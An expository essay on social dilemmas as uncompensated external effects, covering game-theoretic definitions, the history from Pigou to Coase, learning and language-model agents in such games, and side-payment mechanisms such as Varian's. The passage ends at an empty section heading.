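# Social dilemmas as games with external effects, and whether AI agents can resolve them

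## Games, external effects and artificial agents: the background

In a social dilemma, each participant does what is best for itself, and all of them end up worse off than they could have been. Examples range from traffic jams and shared kitchens that nobody cleans to climate change. CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a unit of a free economics textbook, attributes these dilemmas to people not taking adequate account of how their actions affect others. Economists have studied these effects for more than a century, and game theorists have studied the choices that follow from them since 1950. Computer scientists now build artificial agents that face the same choices when they interact with one another and with people.

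### A mill and a fishery

Suppose that waste from a mill kills fish at a fishery downstream, and that a filter would cost the mill 1 (say, a thousand pounds a week) and save the fishery fish worth 2. The two businesses together would gain 1 from the filter. But the mill would bear the cost and the fishery would get the saving, so a mill owner who looks only at the mill's accounts will not buy it. The dead fish are an external effect, or externality, which is a gain or loss in welfare that one party's action causes another without payment or agreement.

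An effect is called "external" when the affected party is outside the exchange that produces it. OpenStax's *The Economics of Pollution* gives the example of an outdoor concert. The promoter and the ticket buyers may both be content with their bargain, but a household half a mile away hears the music in its dining room and has no say. The fishery is likewise outside the exchange between the mill and its customers.

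The effect must also be "uncompensated". If the mill had to pay the fishery for its losses, its owner would choose a filter costing 1 over a bill of 2. The waste would be just as deadly to fish, but the mill would now pay for the harm. Economists call this internalising the effect. They also exclude effects that work only through prices. *Externalities*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of an oil refinery that causes an externality by fouling a fishery's water. If the refinery's output merely changes the price the fishery pays for oil, it does not cause an externality in the sense that makes markets inefficient, because in a competitive market what one side loses through the price the other side gains.

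According to the same chapter, an upstream firm that has no filter to buy should always cut back at least a little. If the firm already employs the workforce that earns it the most, a very small reduction in labour costs it almost nothing, because profit is nearly flat around its maximum. The cleaner water raises the catch downstream by enough to outweigh that loss, so total profit goes up. This holds even if the pollution is light and the owner is careful, as long as the owner maximised one firm's profit without counting the other's.

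### The same effect as a game

In the river case, the fishery does not affect the mill, so the mill has no reason to regret the arrangement. Suppose instead that two firms share a lake, and each pollutes the water the other uses. Each firm starts with an income of 1 and can install a filter that costs it 1 and benefits the other firm by 2.

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The players are the parties who choose, here firms A and B. An action is an option open to a player, and a payoff is a number for how well a player does in a given outcome. To cooperate is to take the action that lowers the player's own payoff and raises the other's (here, installing the filter), and to defect is to decline to take it. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

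| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is therefore A's dominant action, meaning the one that gives a player more whatever the other does, and by symmetry it is B's as well. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each. This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions from which no player can gain by changing its own action alone. A firm that installed a filter by itself would drop from 1 to 0. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would raise both payoffs from 1 to 2, which makes it a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

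A formula contains the whole table. Let *p* be the probability with which a player cooperates, so that 0 means never and 1 means always. Player *i*, facing player *j*, then expects

u_i = 1 + 2p_j − p_i

The last term is what player *i* loses by cooperating. The middle term is the external effect, which player *i* does not control. If A raises its probability of cooperating by 0.1, A loses 0.1 and B gains 0.2.

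This game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, the most heavily studied social dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), last revised in October 2025, contains a version that involves no harm. Bill's cap is blue and Rose's is red, and each likes the other's colour better. Each must decide separately whether to keep the cap or give it away. If each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2, the payoffs are those in the table. The dilemma arises because each can receive a cap without giving one up. It seldom arises in ordinary trade, such as in a shop, where the customer gets the cap only by paying for it.

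### Where the two ideas come from

Medema's (2020) history of externality theory, *“Exceptional and Unimportant”?*, traces it to the nineteenth century, before the Cambridge economist A. C. Pigou, whom economists usually credit. John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick had already described self-interested conduct that harmed bystanders, though both hesitated to recommend government intervention because they feared it would do more harm than the conduct itself. Alfred Marshall contributed the term "external", but with a narrower meaning. In *Principles of Economics* (1890), he used "external economies" for the savings a firm gets from the general development of its industry, and "internal economies" for those it gets from its own resources and management.

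In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), Pigou compared what an investment yields to the investor with what it yields to society, and looked for cases where the two differ. Some of his examples benefit other people, such as a lamp at a private door that also lights the street, a lighthouse that cannot conveniently charge passing ships a toll, and scientific research. Others harm them, such as a game preserve whose rabbits overrun a neighbour's crops. In all these cases, Pigou wrote, "payment cannot be exacted from the benefited parties or compensation enforced" for the injured. Because the people affected are outside the contract, the contracting parties cannot remove the problem by rewriting it, so Pigou proposed taxes and bounties instead. Ronald Coase disputed that approach in 1960.

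Economists wrote little about external effects between Pigou and Coase. Medema finds almost no discussion of them in the journals from 1920 to the mid-1950s, and the leading works on welfare economics mostly mentioned them in passing and assumed them away. James Meade revived the subject in 1952 with the example of a beekeeper and an apple farmer. In his model, honey output depends on the beekeeper's labour and capital and also on the farmer's apple output, because the bees feed on the blossom and the beekeeper pays nothing for it. One party's action therefore appears in the other's equation, just as p_j appears in u_i above. In 1954, Tibor Scitovsky called this "direct interdependence", meaning dependence that does not pass through the market. He thought most of it was rare or unimportant, apart from the effect of one consumer's satisfaction on another's.

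Game theorists had meanwhile reached the same structure without considering external effects. In January 1950 Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood, at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row for pennies, to see whether real players would settle at the Nash equilibrium. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth 1993) reports that the payoffs were unequal. Equilibrium play throughout would have earned one player nothing and the other 50 cents, while steady cooperation would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar. They actually earned 40 and 65 cents, a little over half of the possible joint gain from cooperating. Dresher and Flood took this as evidence against the equilibrium prediction. John Nash replied that a hundred rounds between the same two people are one long game, in which each can react to the other, and not a hundred separate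 tests. He was right about the design, so the experiment does not show what the two would have done had they met only once. Roth notes that later experimenters have many times found the same kind of outcome, somewhere between equilibrium and full cooperation.

A few months later, Albert Tucker invented a story about two prisoners to explain the game to an audience of psychologists at Stanford. Two suspects are held in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both kept silent. *Chapter Introductions for "Readings in Games and Information"*, a reading list by the economist Eric Rasmusen, dates Tucker's notes to May 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tucker probably did not coin the name "prisoner's dilemma", though many accounts credit him with it. The earliest known use in print is in a 1957 book by Luce and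 Raiffa.

### Two kinds of artificial agent

Researchers put two rather different sorts of machine into these games.

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation it can observe. In a large simulated world, the policy is usually a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers. In a single round of the lake game, the policy is one number, *p*, and the reward is the payoff.

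The term −p_i means that an agent's reward falls by the same amount as its own *p* rises, so an agent that follows the slope of its reward will reduce *p* at every update. If two such agents learn side by side, both starting at *p* = 0.5, each initially expects a reward of 1.5. If each reduces *p* by 0.1 per update, an agent gains 0.1 from its own change and loses 0.2 from the other's. After five updates both always defect, and each earns 1. Each agent has optimised its reward correctly, but the reward leaves out the external effect, as the mill's accounts did.

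A language-model agent gets to its move by another route. Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous quantity of text, and then train it further to follow instructions. To turn the model into a player, an experimenter describes the game in words, asks for a choice, and uses a program to convert the reply into an action. The payoffs are part of the description. In the usual set-up they do not alter the model while the game runs, and earlier rounds affect later ones only because the experimenter adds them to the text. (Developers often use reinforcement learning in training language models too, so the contrast concerns how the agent comes to act in the game at hand.)

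This creates a problem of interpretation that does not arise with simple learners. A Google Scholar search for "prisoner's dilemma" in 2025 returned 62,000 results, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A model trained on a broad range of published text has very likely seen the standard payoff table and many arguments about the right move. Its choice to cooperate or defect may therefore owe more to familiarity with the puzzle than to any disposition that would carry over to an unfamiliar case.

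### What cooperative AI aims at

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed a field of research devoted to such situations. They observed that much work in artificial intelligence had gone into making individual systems more capable, and thought it was time to work also on the ability of groups to solve problems together. They defined cooperative AI as research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. This includes cases where everyone wants the same thing, but they stressed the need for work on mixed motives, where trust, deception and broken promises become relevant.

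They name four capabilities that cooperation needs and illustrate them with self-driving cars. Understanding means grasping others' beliefs, aims and abilities, including whether a pedestrian with a phone has noticed the car. Communication includes quickly and precisely warning the vehicles behind about debris on the road. Commitment is the ability to bind oneself. For example, one driver may make room for another to cross several lanes only if the other will move on and not stay in the gap. Institutions are the rules and structures around the players, from informal norms to courts. On the road, they might include a well-designed congestion charge.

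Some of these capabilities help more than others in the lake game. In a single round, understanding the other firm better changes nothing, because defecting pays more whatever the other firm does, and each firm can work this out from its own payoffs. Talk alone does little for players who care only about those payoffs. *Externalities* gives the example of students graded by rank. They could all agree to work less and keep the same grades, but each would then gain by secretly working harder, so the agreement is not self-enforcing. Commitment and institutions can do more because they can change which actions are available to the players or the payoffs from those actions. Understanding and communication become more useful when the players meet again, or when they care about keeping their promises.

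Dafoe and colleagues also warn that partners who cooperate well can use the same skills to exclude others, and that some abilities that support cooperation are close to those that support coercion.

### Four ways to make the other's payoff count

For A to cooperate, something has to make the 2 that B receives affect A's decision. The most direct way is for B to pay A. If B pays 1.5 whenever A cooperates, A gains 0.5 by cooperating, and B, who receives a benefit worth 2, also gains 0.5.

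Reciprocity requires no payments, but it does require later interactions in which cooperation can be returned. Suppose A gives up 1 by cooperating and gains 2 when B cooperates. If A's cooperation today raises the chance that B cooperates tomorrow by more than one half, A can expect a return of more than 1, which exceeds what A gave up. This also works when the return comes from a third person who has heard how A behaved.

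Emotion can lead people to cooperate even when they expect nothing in return. Someone who would find the guilt of defecting worse than the loss of 1 will cooperate with a stranger they meet only once. People also have a reason to cooperate if they expect defecting to anger their partner.

The remaining way is commitment to a relationship, meaning a disposition to stay with a partner or group and bear costs for it even when a better offer exists. A committed person does not weigh the cost of 1 each time.

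These motives are hard to separate in real communities. Farmers around Valencia have had a water court since the Middle Ages to settle disputes over irrigation. Its rulings have no legal force, yet farmers almost always comply, and CORE Econ attributes the court's power entirely to the respect of the community. We can't tell from the court's long record whether farmers comply out of concern for their reputation, shame or loyalty to their neighbours. An experimenter who builds artificial players can give them only one of these motives, or an imitation of it.

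## When an external effect makes a social dilemma

The mill on the river and the two firms on the lake all cause external effects, but only the firms on the lake face a dilemma. Telling the two situations apart requires exact definitions, which economists were slow to supply. Buchanan and Stubblebine (1962) complained in *Externality* that rigorous definitions of external effects were hard to find, although the concept dominated the theory of economic policy. Arrow (1969), in *The Organization of Economic Activity*, still saw no clear general definition in the literature.

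### Two definitions of an external effect

Buchanan and Stubblebine define an externality as one person's activity appearing in another person's utility function, a formula for how well off that person is given everything that affects them. This definition is broad, so they added a test for which externalities matter to efficiency. Knowledge Problem's *Anatomy of Market Failure II*, a commentary on their paper, explains the test with a front garden that delights the neighbours. If a neighbour would pay $20 to see more flowers, and the $20 would persuade the gardener to plant more, the two have an unused opportunity to trade and the externality is "Pareto-relevant". If the gardener has already planted so much that another $20 makes no difference, the payment would only move money from one to the other. The neighbour still enjoys the garden, so the externality exists, but there is nothing to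 correct. Buchanan and Stubblebine concluded that an externality is not by itself an argument for intervention.

In the lake game, a filter costs one firm 1 and benefits the other by 2. If the other firm paid between 1 and 2 for the filter, both firms would be better off, so the effect is Pareto-relevant. If the filter benefited the other firm by only 0.5, the effect would still be external, but no payment could leave both firms better off.

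Buchanan expected people to make such payments readily. Marciano (2010), in *Why markets do not fail*, traces this view to Buchanan's work in the early 1950s on public services and congested roads, where each extra driver slows the others. Richard Musgrave had argued the opposite in 1939, reasoning that governments would not have to enforce taxes if people were willing to contribute. The players in the lake game cannot pay each other, so the definitions don't depend on who was right.

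Arrow defines externalities in terms of markets. He considers an economy in which each person's utility may depend on what everybody consumes, and treats A's use of a good, as B experiences it, as a separate commodity with its own price. With *n* people and *m* goods there are *n*²*m* such commodities, and the standard theorems apply to them, including the theorem that a competitive equilibrium is efficient. The interdependence therefore causes inefficiency only because these commodities have no markets. Berta (2017), in *On the definition of externality as a missing market*, traces the modern definition of an externality, an effect on someone's welfare that has no price, to Arrow's analysis.

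Arrow gives two reasons why the markets are missing. Sellers often cannot exclude people who don't pay, as with clean air, and each of the relabelled commodities has only one buyer and one seller. Arrow thought the second reason better explained the missing market for lighthouse services. A keeper who knew when each ship was coming could switch off the light for ships that had not paid, but if only one ship is in range at a time, there is no competition to set the price. Similarly, in the lake example, "A's filter, as B experiences it" has one possible seller and one possible buyer, and any price between 1 and 2 would suit them both.

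According to Berta, the definition does not specify whether the effect must be unintended, and several economists tried to restrict the term to accidental side effects. This makes no difference to a payoff table, because the fish die whether the mill owner is careless or malicious. Arrow himself raised the harder question of whether someone who merely disapproves of another person's private conduct suffers an external effect. If so, everything that anyone cares about counts as an external effect. Experimenters mostly avoid this problem by paying their players in money or points and counting only those.

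In a game, an external effect occurs when one player's payoff depends on another's action and no payment compensates for this. In the lake game, where player i's payoff is u_i = 1 + 2p_j − p_i, the external effect is the term 2p_j.

### From effect to dilemma

The psychologist Robyn Dawes defined social dilemmas by two properties. According to Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, each individual gets a higher payoff from defecting than from cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all are better off if all cooperate than if all defect. To write this for *N* players, let C(m) be the payoff to each cooperator when *m* players cooperate, and D(m) the payoff to each defector. Then

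D(m) > C(m + 1) for every *m* from 0 to *N* − 1, and

D(0) < C(N).

The first line compares a player's two choices when *m* of the others cooperate. The lake game satisfies it because defecting is each firm's dominant action, and satisfies the second because 1 is less than 2.

The two lines together imply an external effect, though it appears in neither. If no player's action affected anyone else, each player would lose by cooperating whatever the others did, so universal cooperation would leave everyone worse off.

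*Factors Influencing Cooperation in Commons Dilemmas* (Kopelman, Weber and Messick, 2002) includes the external effect in its definition of a social dilemma. Defecting is always more profitable to the individual than cooperating, but it always harms others, and the total harm is greater than the individual's profit. For example, a firm on the lake that declines to install a filter saves 1 and deprives the other firm of 2.

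They credit this formulation to Dawes, among others, but Dawes considered defining dilemmas by the size of the externality and decided against it. That definition would require comparing different people's payoffs, which he thought was simple in most cases but not all. His example of a hard case was a pollution alert, when it is difficult to weigh a driver's convenience against the harm to a cyclist's lungs. His own two properties only require comparing a single person's payoffs in different outcomes.

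Whether the harm from defection exceeds the gain can depend on the units used for each firm's payoffs. Suppose firm B's payoffs are now measured in units ten times as large, so that a benefit of 2 becomes 0.2. A's defection then raises A's payoff by 1 and lowers B's by 0.2, so the harm no longer exceeds the gain. Dawes's conditions still hold, because both firms rank the four outcomes exactly as before. If both firms' payoffs are measured in pounds, the harm and the gain can be compared, provided that a pound matters equally to both.

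For players in identical positions, the two definitions usually come to the same thing. Let cooperating cost a player *c* and give the other *b*, so that

u_i = 1 + bp_j − cp_i.

Dawes's conditions and those of Kopelman and colleagues both become c > 0 and b > c. The condition b > c is also Buchanan and Stubblebine's test of relevance, because it allows a payment that would benefit both parties.

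The definitions give different results when the players' positions are unequal. The mill owner saves 1 by going without a filter and the fishery loses 2 as a result, so the mill's choice meets all three of Kopelman and colleagues' conditions. But the mill owner would be worse off with the filter and gets nothing from the fishery in return, so not everyone gains from cooperation. The outcome is therefore inefficient but not a dilemma in Dawes's sense, which also requires each player to gain more from the others' cooperation than it gives up by cooperating.

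### Three players and a pasture

A public good benefits people whether or not they paid for it. Suppose three players each have 1 unit of money and may put it into a common fund. An organiser multiplies the fund by 1.5 and divides it equally among all three. A player who contributes 1 gets 0.5 back and so loses 0.5, while the other two players get 0.5 each. The external benefit is therefore 1, twice the private cost, as in the lake example.

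| Number who contribute | Each contributor gets | Each non-contributor gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | – |

A player gets 0.5 more by keeping the money, whatever the others do, yet all three get 1.5 if everyone contributes and only 1 if nobody does. This dilemma exists only when the multiplier is between 1 and 3. Below 1, contributing reduces the group's total payoff. Above 3, a contributor gets back more than the 1 they put in, so contributing is in their own interest.

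Dawes describes a similar five-player game called "give some", in which each player may keep $8 or give $3 to each of the other four. Each ends up with $8 if all keep and $12 if all give. Dawes cites a proof by Henry Hamburger that such games are equivalent to each player playing the same two-person game against every other player at once. The three-player fund is the lake game with payoffs a quarter as large, since a contributor loses 0.25 for each of the two partners and gives each of them 0.5.

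The equivalence covers little beyond the payoffs in a single round. Dawes warns that a repeated two-person Prisoner's Dilemma differs from most social dilemmas in three ways: all the harm of defecting falls on one person, neither player can hide what they did, and each can directly punish or reward the other on the next move. In a large group, the harm is spread over many people, a defector may go unnoticed, and punishing defectors by withholding cooperation also hurts those who cooperated. We should therefore expect better results from two-player games than from large groups.

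The external effect can also be a harm. In Dawes's "take some" game, three players each hold up a red or a blue chip. Blue earns $1. Red earns $3, but costs every player, including the one who chose it, a fine of $1. Choosing red therefore gains a player $1 and takes $2 in total from the other two. The difference between giving and taking is partly a matter of where one starts counting. If *q* is the probability of defecting, so that q = 1 − p, the lake game becomes

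u_i = 2 + q_i − 2q_j.

Now each firm starts with 2, and a firm that pollutes gains 1 and destroys 2 of the other firm's. Every payoff is the same as before.

The best-known negative case is Garrett Hardin's "Tragedy of the Commons" (1968), in which herders share a pasture. Each keeps all the proceeds from an extra animal, while all of them share the damage from overgrazing. Hardin put the gain at nearly +1 and the herder's share of the loss at only a fraction of −1. Dawes points out that this isn't yet a dilemma, because the total loss has to be larger than the gain. In his example, ten herders each have one bull weighing 1,000 pounds, but if an eleventh bull is added, every bull weighs only 900. The herder who adds it now has 1,800 pounds of cattle, a gain of 800, while the other nine lose 100 pounds each. Their combined loss is 900 pounds, so the total weight of cattle on the pasture falls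 by 100.

### When the cost of cooperating depends on the other player

In the lake game, cooperating costs a firm 1 whether or not the other firm cooperates. Economists call such an external effect separable. The term appears in the work of Otto Davis and Andrew Whinston, who in 1962 modeled externalities as a game between two firms whose production affects each other's costs. According to *Separability and vanishing externalities* (Montgomery 1976), an externality between them is separable if a firm's marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, does not depend on the level of the externality.

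Suppose firm A makes *a* units, firm B makes *b* units, and A sells each unit for 10. If A's total cost is *a*² + *b*, B's production reduces A's profit, but A still earns most by making 5 units, however much B makes. If A's cost is *a*² + *ab*, each unit that B makes raises the cost of every unit that A makes. A should then make 5 units if B makes none, but only 3 if B makes 4. The effect is non-separable, and A has no dominant action. Each firm has to guess how much the other will make.

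Davis and Whinston argued that taxes and private bargaining were likely to lead two such firms to the best joint result only if the effects were separable. Montgomery thought even this was too optimistic, arguing that the assumptions needed for taxes and bargaining to work properly rule out externalities in any observable situation.

Dawes's pasture becomes non-separable if his figures continue at the same rate, so that each additional bull takes another 100 pounds off every animal. The first herder to add a bull gains 800 pounds. A herder who adds one after eight others have done so gains nothing, and one who does so after nine others loses 100 pounds. Defecting is therefore not always the best choice, so the first of Dawes's conditions fails. But once eight herders have added a bull, none can gain by changing course. The 18 bulls then weigh 200 pounds each, and every herder has 200 or 400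 pounds of cattle, when each would have had 1,000 if none had added one.

These herders still seem to be in a social dilemma, even though the last two have no reason to make it worse. Dawes's definition is too narrow for many real shared resources, though it is clear and easy to apply.

### External effects without a dilemma

Changing one or two numbers in the lake game turns it into quite different games. The table gives a player's own payoff in each case.

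| Game | Both cooperate | Cooperates alone | Defects alone | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake game (Prisoner's Dilemma) | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Harmony game | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Constant-sum game | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Chicken | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 3.5 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

In the harmony game, the filter also protects the machinery of the firm that installs it, so cooperating gives that firm a net gain of 1 and still benefits the other by 2. The formula becomes u_i = 1 + 2p_j + p_i. The external effect is as large as before and still unpaid, but neither firm has a reason to defect. Dawes makes the same point by comparing Hardin with Adam Smith. In his view, they were describing different situations rather than disagreeing about self-interest. In Hardin's, pursuing profit harms others more than it benefits the person pursuing it, while in Smith's it helps them.

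The constant-sum game has u_i = 1 + p_j − p_i. A player who cooperates gives up 1 and the other gains 1, so the total is 2 in every outcome. (Subtracting 1 from every payoff makes the game zero-sum.) Each player's action greatly affects the other's payoff, and both defect, but they lose nothing by it because each would also get 1 if both cooperated.

Chicken and the Stag Hunt are harder to place. Both have non-separable effects, and in both the best action depends on what the other player does. Chicken is named after the contest in which two drivers head straight at each other and the one who swerves loses face. The lake becomes a game of Chicken if one filter is enough to save the water from ruin. Each firm would rather the other installed it, but would install one itself if the other refused. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.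 The version in the table would fit a lake where a valuable fish returns only if both firms install filters. A firm then wants to cooperate only if the other does.

Neither game meets the conditions set by Dawes or by Kopelman and colleagues, because defecting is not always more profitable. Yet the players in either game may well end up with less than they could have had. A wider definition includes both games but has a drawback.

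### Whether a dilemma depends on a theory of behaviour

In *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation*, Raub, Buskens and Corten (2014) define a social dilemma as a game whose "solution", the combination of actions that rational players would choose, leaves every player worse off than some other outcome would. They call the concept "theory dependent". The payoff table alone does not determine the solution, so one also needs a theory of how people play.

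In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both Nash equilibria. If rational players always choose the equilibrium that is better for both, each gets 3.5 and there is no dilemma. But if each player has no idea what the other will do, and assigns a probability of one half to cooperation, each expects 1.75 from cooperating and 2 from defecting. Both then defect and get 1 each, so the game is a dilemma. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff only if the other player is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate.

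Whether Chicken is a social dilemma similarly depends on the theory used to solve it. If only one firm installs the filter, the outcome is unfair, but neither firm can gain by switching and no other outcome is better for both. But two identical firms that cannot communicate have no way to decide which one installs it. In the only equilibrium that treats them alike, each installs the filter with probability one-third and has an expected payoff of about 1.67, less than the 2 each would get if both installed it.

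The wider definition also includes dilemmas in which only one player is tempted. Raub and colleagues discuss the Investment Game, where one player can send money to another, the amount grows on the way, and the recipient decides how much to return. Suppose each player has 1 and the money doubles. If the sender gives 1, the recipient has 3 and can return 1.5, leaving both with 1.5. A recipient who cares only about money returns nothing. A sender who expects this sends nothing, and both stay at 1. The sender holds back out of caution, not from a wish to exploit anybody. The recipient's refusal costs the sender no more than it saves the recipient, because money doesn't grow on the way back. Kopelman and colleagues' conditions therefore exclude this game, although both players lose from the lack of trust.

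These calculations all assume that players care only about their own payoffs. Raub and colleagues make this assumption in most of their examples but stress that game theory does not require it. If A values each unit of B's payoff at a fraction *w* of a unit of its own, cooperating in the lake game is worth 2*w* − 1 to A, and A will cooperate if *w* is above one half. Some concern for others is common. Dawes remarks that few people would take $500 for themselves and nothing for a friend over $498 each. But choosing $498 each requires a *w* of only about 0.004, so it is weak evidence of how the same people would treat a stranger on the lake.

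Other motives can create a problem even when the payoffs do not. Kopelman and colleagues describe a competitive motive, the desire to maximise the difference between one's own result and the other person's. In the harmony game, cooperating gains a player 1 but gains the other player 2, so a competitive player prefers to defect. Two such players both defect and get 1 each, when they would have got 4 each by cooperating.

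Dawes handled this by separating payoffs from utilities. The payoffs define the dilemma, and the utilities, which include altruism, norms and conscience, determine what people do about it. A person can then cooperate in a dilemma without the definition having to change. This convention is more useful for comparing people with artificial agents, because an experimenter can give both the same payoffs without knowing what motivates either. The theory dependence that Raub and colleagues identify remains for Chicken and the Stag Hunt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is reduced to the assumption that players want more for themselves, because defecting is then best whatever they expect the other player to do. "All worse off" refers only to the players, so members of a cartel can solve their own dilemma at the public's expense, as Raub and colleagues note.

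### Adding time

The definitions so far treat all payoffs as if they arrived together, but in many real cases defecting brings an immediate benefit and later harm. Kopelman and colleagues mention the traditional definition of a commons dilemma, which includes this delay. If everyone defects, the group risks depleting a resource it will need in future. In the laboratory version, players choose their catch over ten fishing seasons, and the fish reproduce more slowly if too few remain. A single payoff table can record the final catch, but it doesn't show that overfishing looks successful in the early seasons.

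People can fail to notice a social dilemma when the benefits of cooperating come much later. Suppose a filter on the lake costs a firm 1 today and benefits the other firm by 2 in ten years. If both firms value a payoff ten years away at less than half its size, the benefit is worth less than 1 to them now, so both prefer no filters to one each. Ten years later, both will wish that each had installed one.

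It seems better to leave delay out of the definition and account for timing in the payoffs, because including delay would bring in problems of a different kind. Dawes discusses the "social trap", a term John Platt introduced in 1973 for behaviour that is rewarding at first and punishing in the long run. Smoking is a social trap, but a smoker who lives alone harms nobody else. Patience would be enough to keep the smoker from smoking, whereas two perfectly patient firms that meet once on the lake will still both defect. Dawes also observes that not all social dilemmas involve a delay.

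When the firms meet repeatedly, however, one firm's choice today can affect what the other does tomorrow. Dawes cites a result by Amnon Rapoport that if players can influence each other's later choices, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is not a dilemma.

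## Paying for the effect: taxes, side payments and contracts

Either firm on the lake could pay the other to install a filter and still be better off. Pigou and Coase disagreed about who should arrange the payment. Later economists worked out which arrangements still hold when every party acts in its own interest, and computer scientists have since built some of them into learning agents.

### Pigou's tax and Coase's reply

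Pigou wanted the government to charge whoever causes an external harm an amount equal to that harm, which is now called a Pigouvian tax. On the lake, each firm without a filter would pay 2, so it would rather spend 1 on the filter. Any tax above 1 would have this effect, but a tax of exactly 2 also gives the right result when costs differ. A firm whose filter would cost 3 pays the tax and goes on polluting. This is better for the two firms and the treasury together, because the filter would cost 1 more than the harm it prevents, a loss that a law requiring filters would impose.

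The difficulty with a tax is knowing how large the harm is. Varian (1994), in *A Solution to the Problem of Externalities When Agents Are Well-Informed*, starts from a regulator who does not know this. A regulator who did could skip the tax and order the right level of production.

Ronald Coase raised a more basic objection in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). He argued that the problem is reciprocal, because letting the mill pollute harms the fishery but stopping it harms the mill, and that the aim should be to avoid the larger harm. The parties may be able to do this themselves. In Coase's example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land. Charness, Frechette and Qin (2005) explain that even if the law lets the cattle trespass, the farmer has a reason to pay the rancher to keep them off, so the result is as efficient as if the law forbade it. This result, known as the Coase theorem,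 requires clear property rights, equally well-informed parties and no transaction costs, which are the costs of finding the other party, agreeing terms and enforcing them.

In the river example, if the mill has the right to pollute, the fishery will pay it between 1 and 2 to install the filter. If the fishery has the right to clean water, the mill will buy the filter for 1 because permission to pollute would cost at least 2. The mill installs the filter in both cases, but it gains in the first and loses 1 in the second. Varian (1995) showed in *Coase, Competition, and Compensation* that Pigou's solution to a simple problem of this kind and one of Coase's solutions are both competitive equilibria, but with different initial endowments.

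### A price between 1 and 2

Suppose that each firm on the lake has made a binding promise to pay the other *s* whenever the other cooperates. Firm *i* then expects

u_i = 1 + (2 − s)p_j + (s − 1)p_i.

If *s* is between 1 and 2, both brackets are positive. The second makes cooperating the dominant action, since a firm now gains s − 1 by it. The first means that a firm still benefits from the other's cooperation after paying for it. With s = 1.5, the table becomes:

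| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **A defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

When both firms cooperate, their payments cancel out. A firm makes a net payment only if it defects while the other cooperates.

This arrangement works only if the promise to pay is binding. Otherwise, a firm that had already benefited from the other's filter would gain 1.5 by breaking its promise, and the other firm, expecting that, would not install the filter. Side payments therefore still require trust or enforcement, but for the payment instead of the filter, which helps if a court can check a bank transfer more easily than the state of a lake.

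### Varian's compensation mechanism

Coase did not specify how the parties should negotiate. Varian proposed a procedure that a regulator can run without knowing the size of the harm, as long as the firms know it.

Suppose the mill sells *x* tonnes of paper at 12 a tonne. Production costs *x*², and the mill's waste costs the fishery another *x*². If the mill doesn't have to pay for the damage, it makes 6 tonnes, earning a profit of 36 and destroying fish worth 36. The mill's profit minus the fishery's loss is highest at 3 tonnes, where it is 18.

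In the first stage of the mechanism, both firms announce a price for the harm done by each tonne. In the second stage, the mill chooses how much to produce. For each tonne, the mill pays a tax equal to the price the fishery announced, and the fishery receives compensation equal to the price the mill announced. The mill also pays a small penalty if the two prices differ.

The mill will always match the fishery's announcement, because its own announcement affects only its penalty and the fishery's compensation. Suppose both announce 8. The mill makes 2 tonnes. One more tonne would cost the fishery 5 but bring it 8 in compensation, so the fishery lowers its announcement to encourage the mill to pollute more. If both announce 2, the mill makes 5 tonnes. The last tonne costs the fishery far more than the 2 it receives in compensation, so the fishery raises its announcement. The only announcement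 that neither firm wants to change is 6. The mill then makes 3 tonnes, and the tax it pays equals the compensation the fishery receives.

This is the game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that each firm's choice at every stage is best from that point on, which rules out empty threats. The game has many other Nash equilibria. Varian also showed that the firms can find the efficient equilibrium by trial and error if the mill repeats the fishery's last announcement and the fishery adjusts its own in small steps towards higher profit.

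The scheme is vulnerable to collusion. If the mill announces a high price and the fishery a low one, the regulator pays out more than it collects, and the firms can share the difference. A large enough penalty for announcing different prices prevents this. With three or more firms, the regulator can also distribute any surplus or deficit among firms whose choices did not cause it.

For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Varian found a simpler version without a regulator. Each player first offers to pay the other for cooperating, and then both choose whether to cooperate. In the lake example, a firm needs a payment of at least 1 to cooperate, and the other firm gains 2 when it does, so each offers 1 and both cooperate. An offer of exactly 1 leaves the recipient indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so a cautious firm would offer slightly more.

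Andreoni and Varian (1999), in *Preplay contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, tested this mechanism on experimental subjects and found encouraging support for it, but also some evidence that the subjects' tastes for cooperation and equity mattered. In the early 1990s Varian had reported more optimistically that subjects quickly converged on the predicted outcome. Charness and colleagues also let players commit to payments before each round, with a new partner each time, and found that payments within a certain range could sustain mutual cooperation. So people do use side payments roughly as the theory predicts. But the theory has each player offer the smallest sum that works, and a recipient who cares about equity may find that sum insulting.

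### Promises that undo each other

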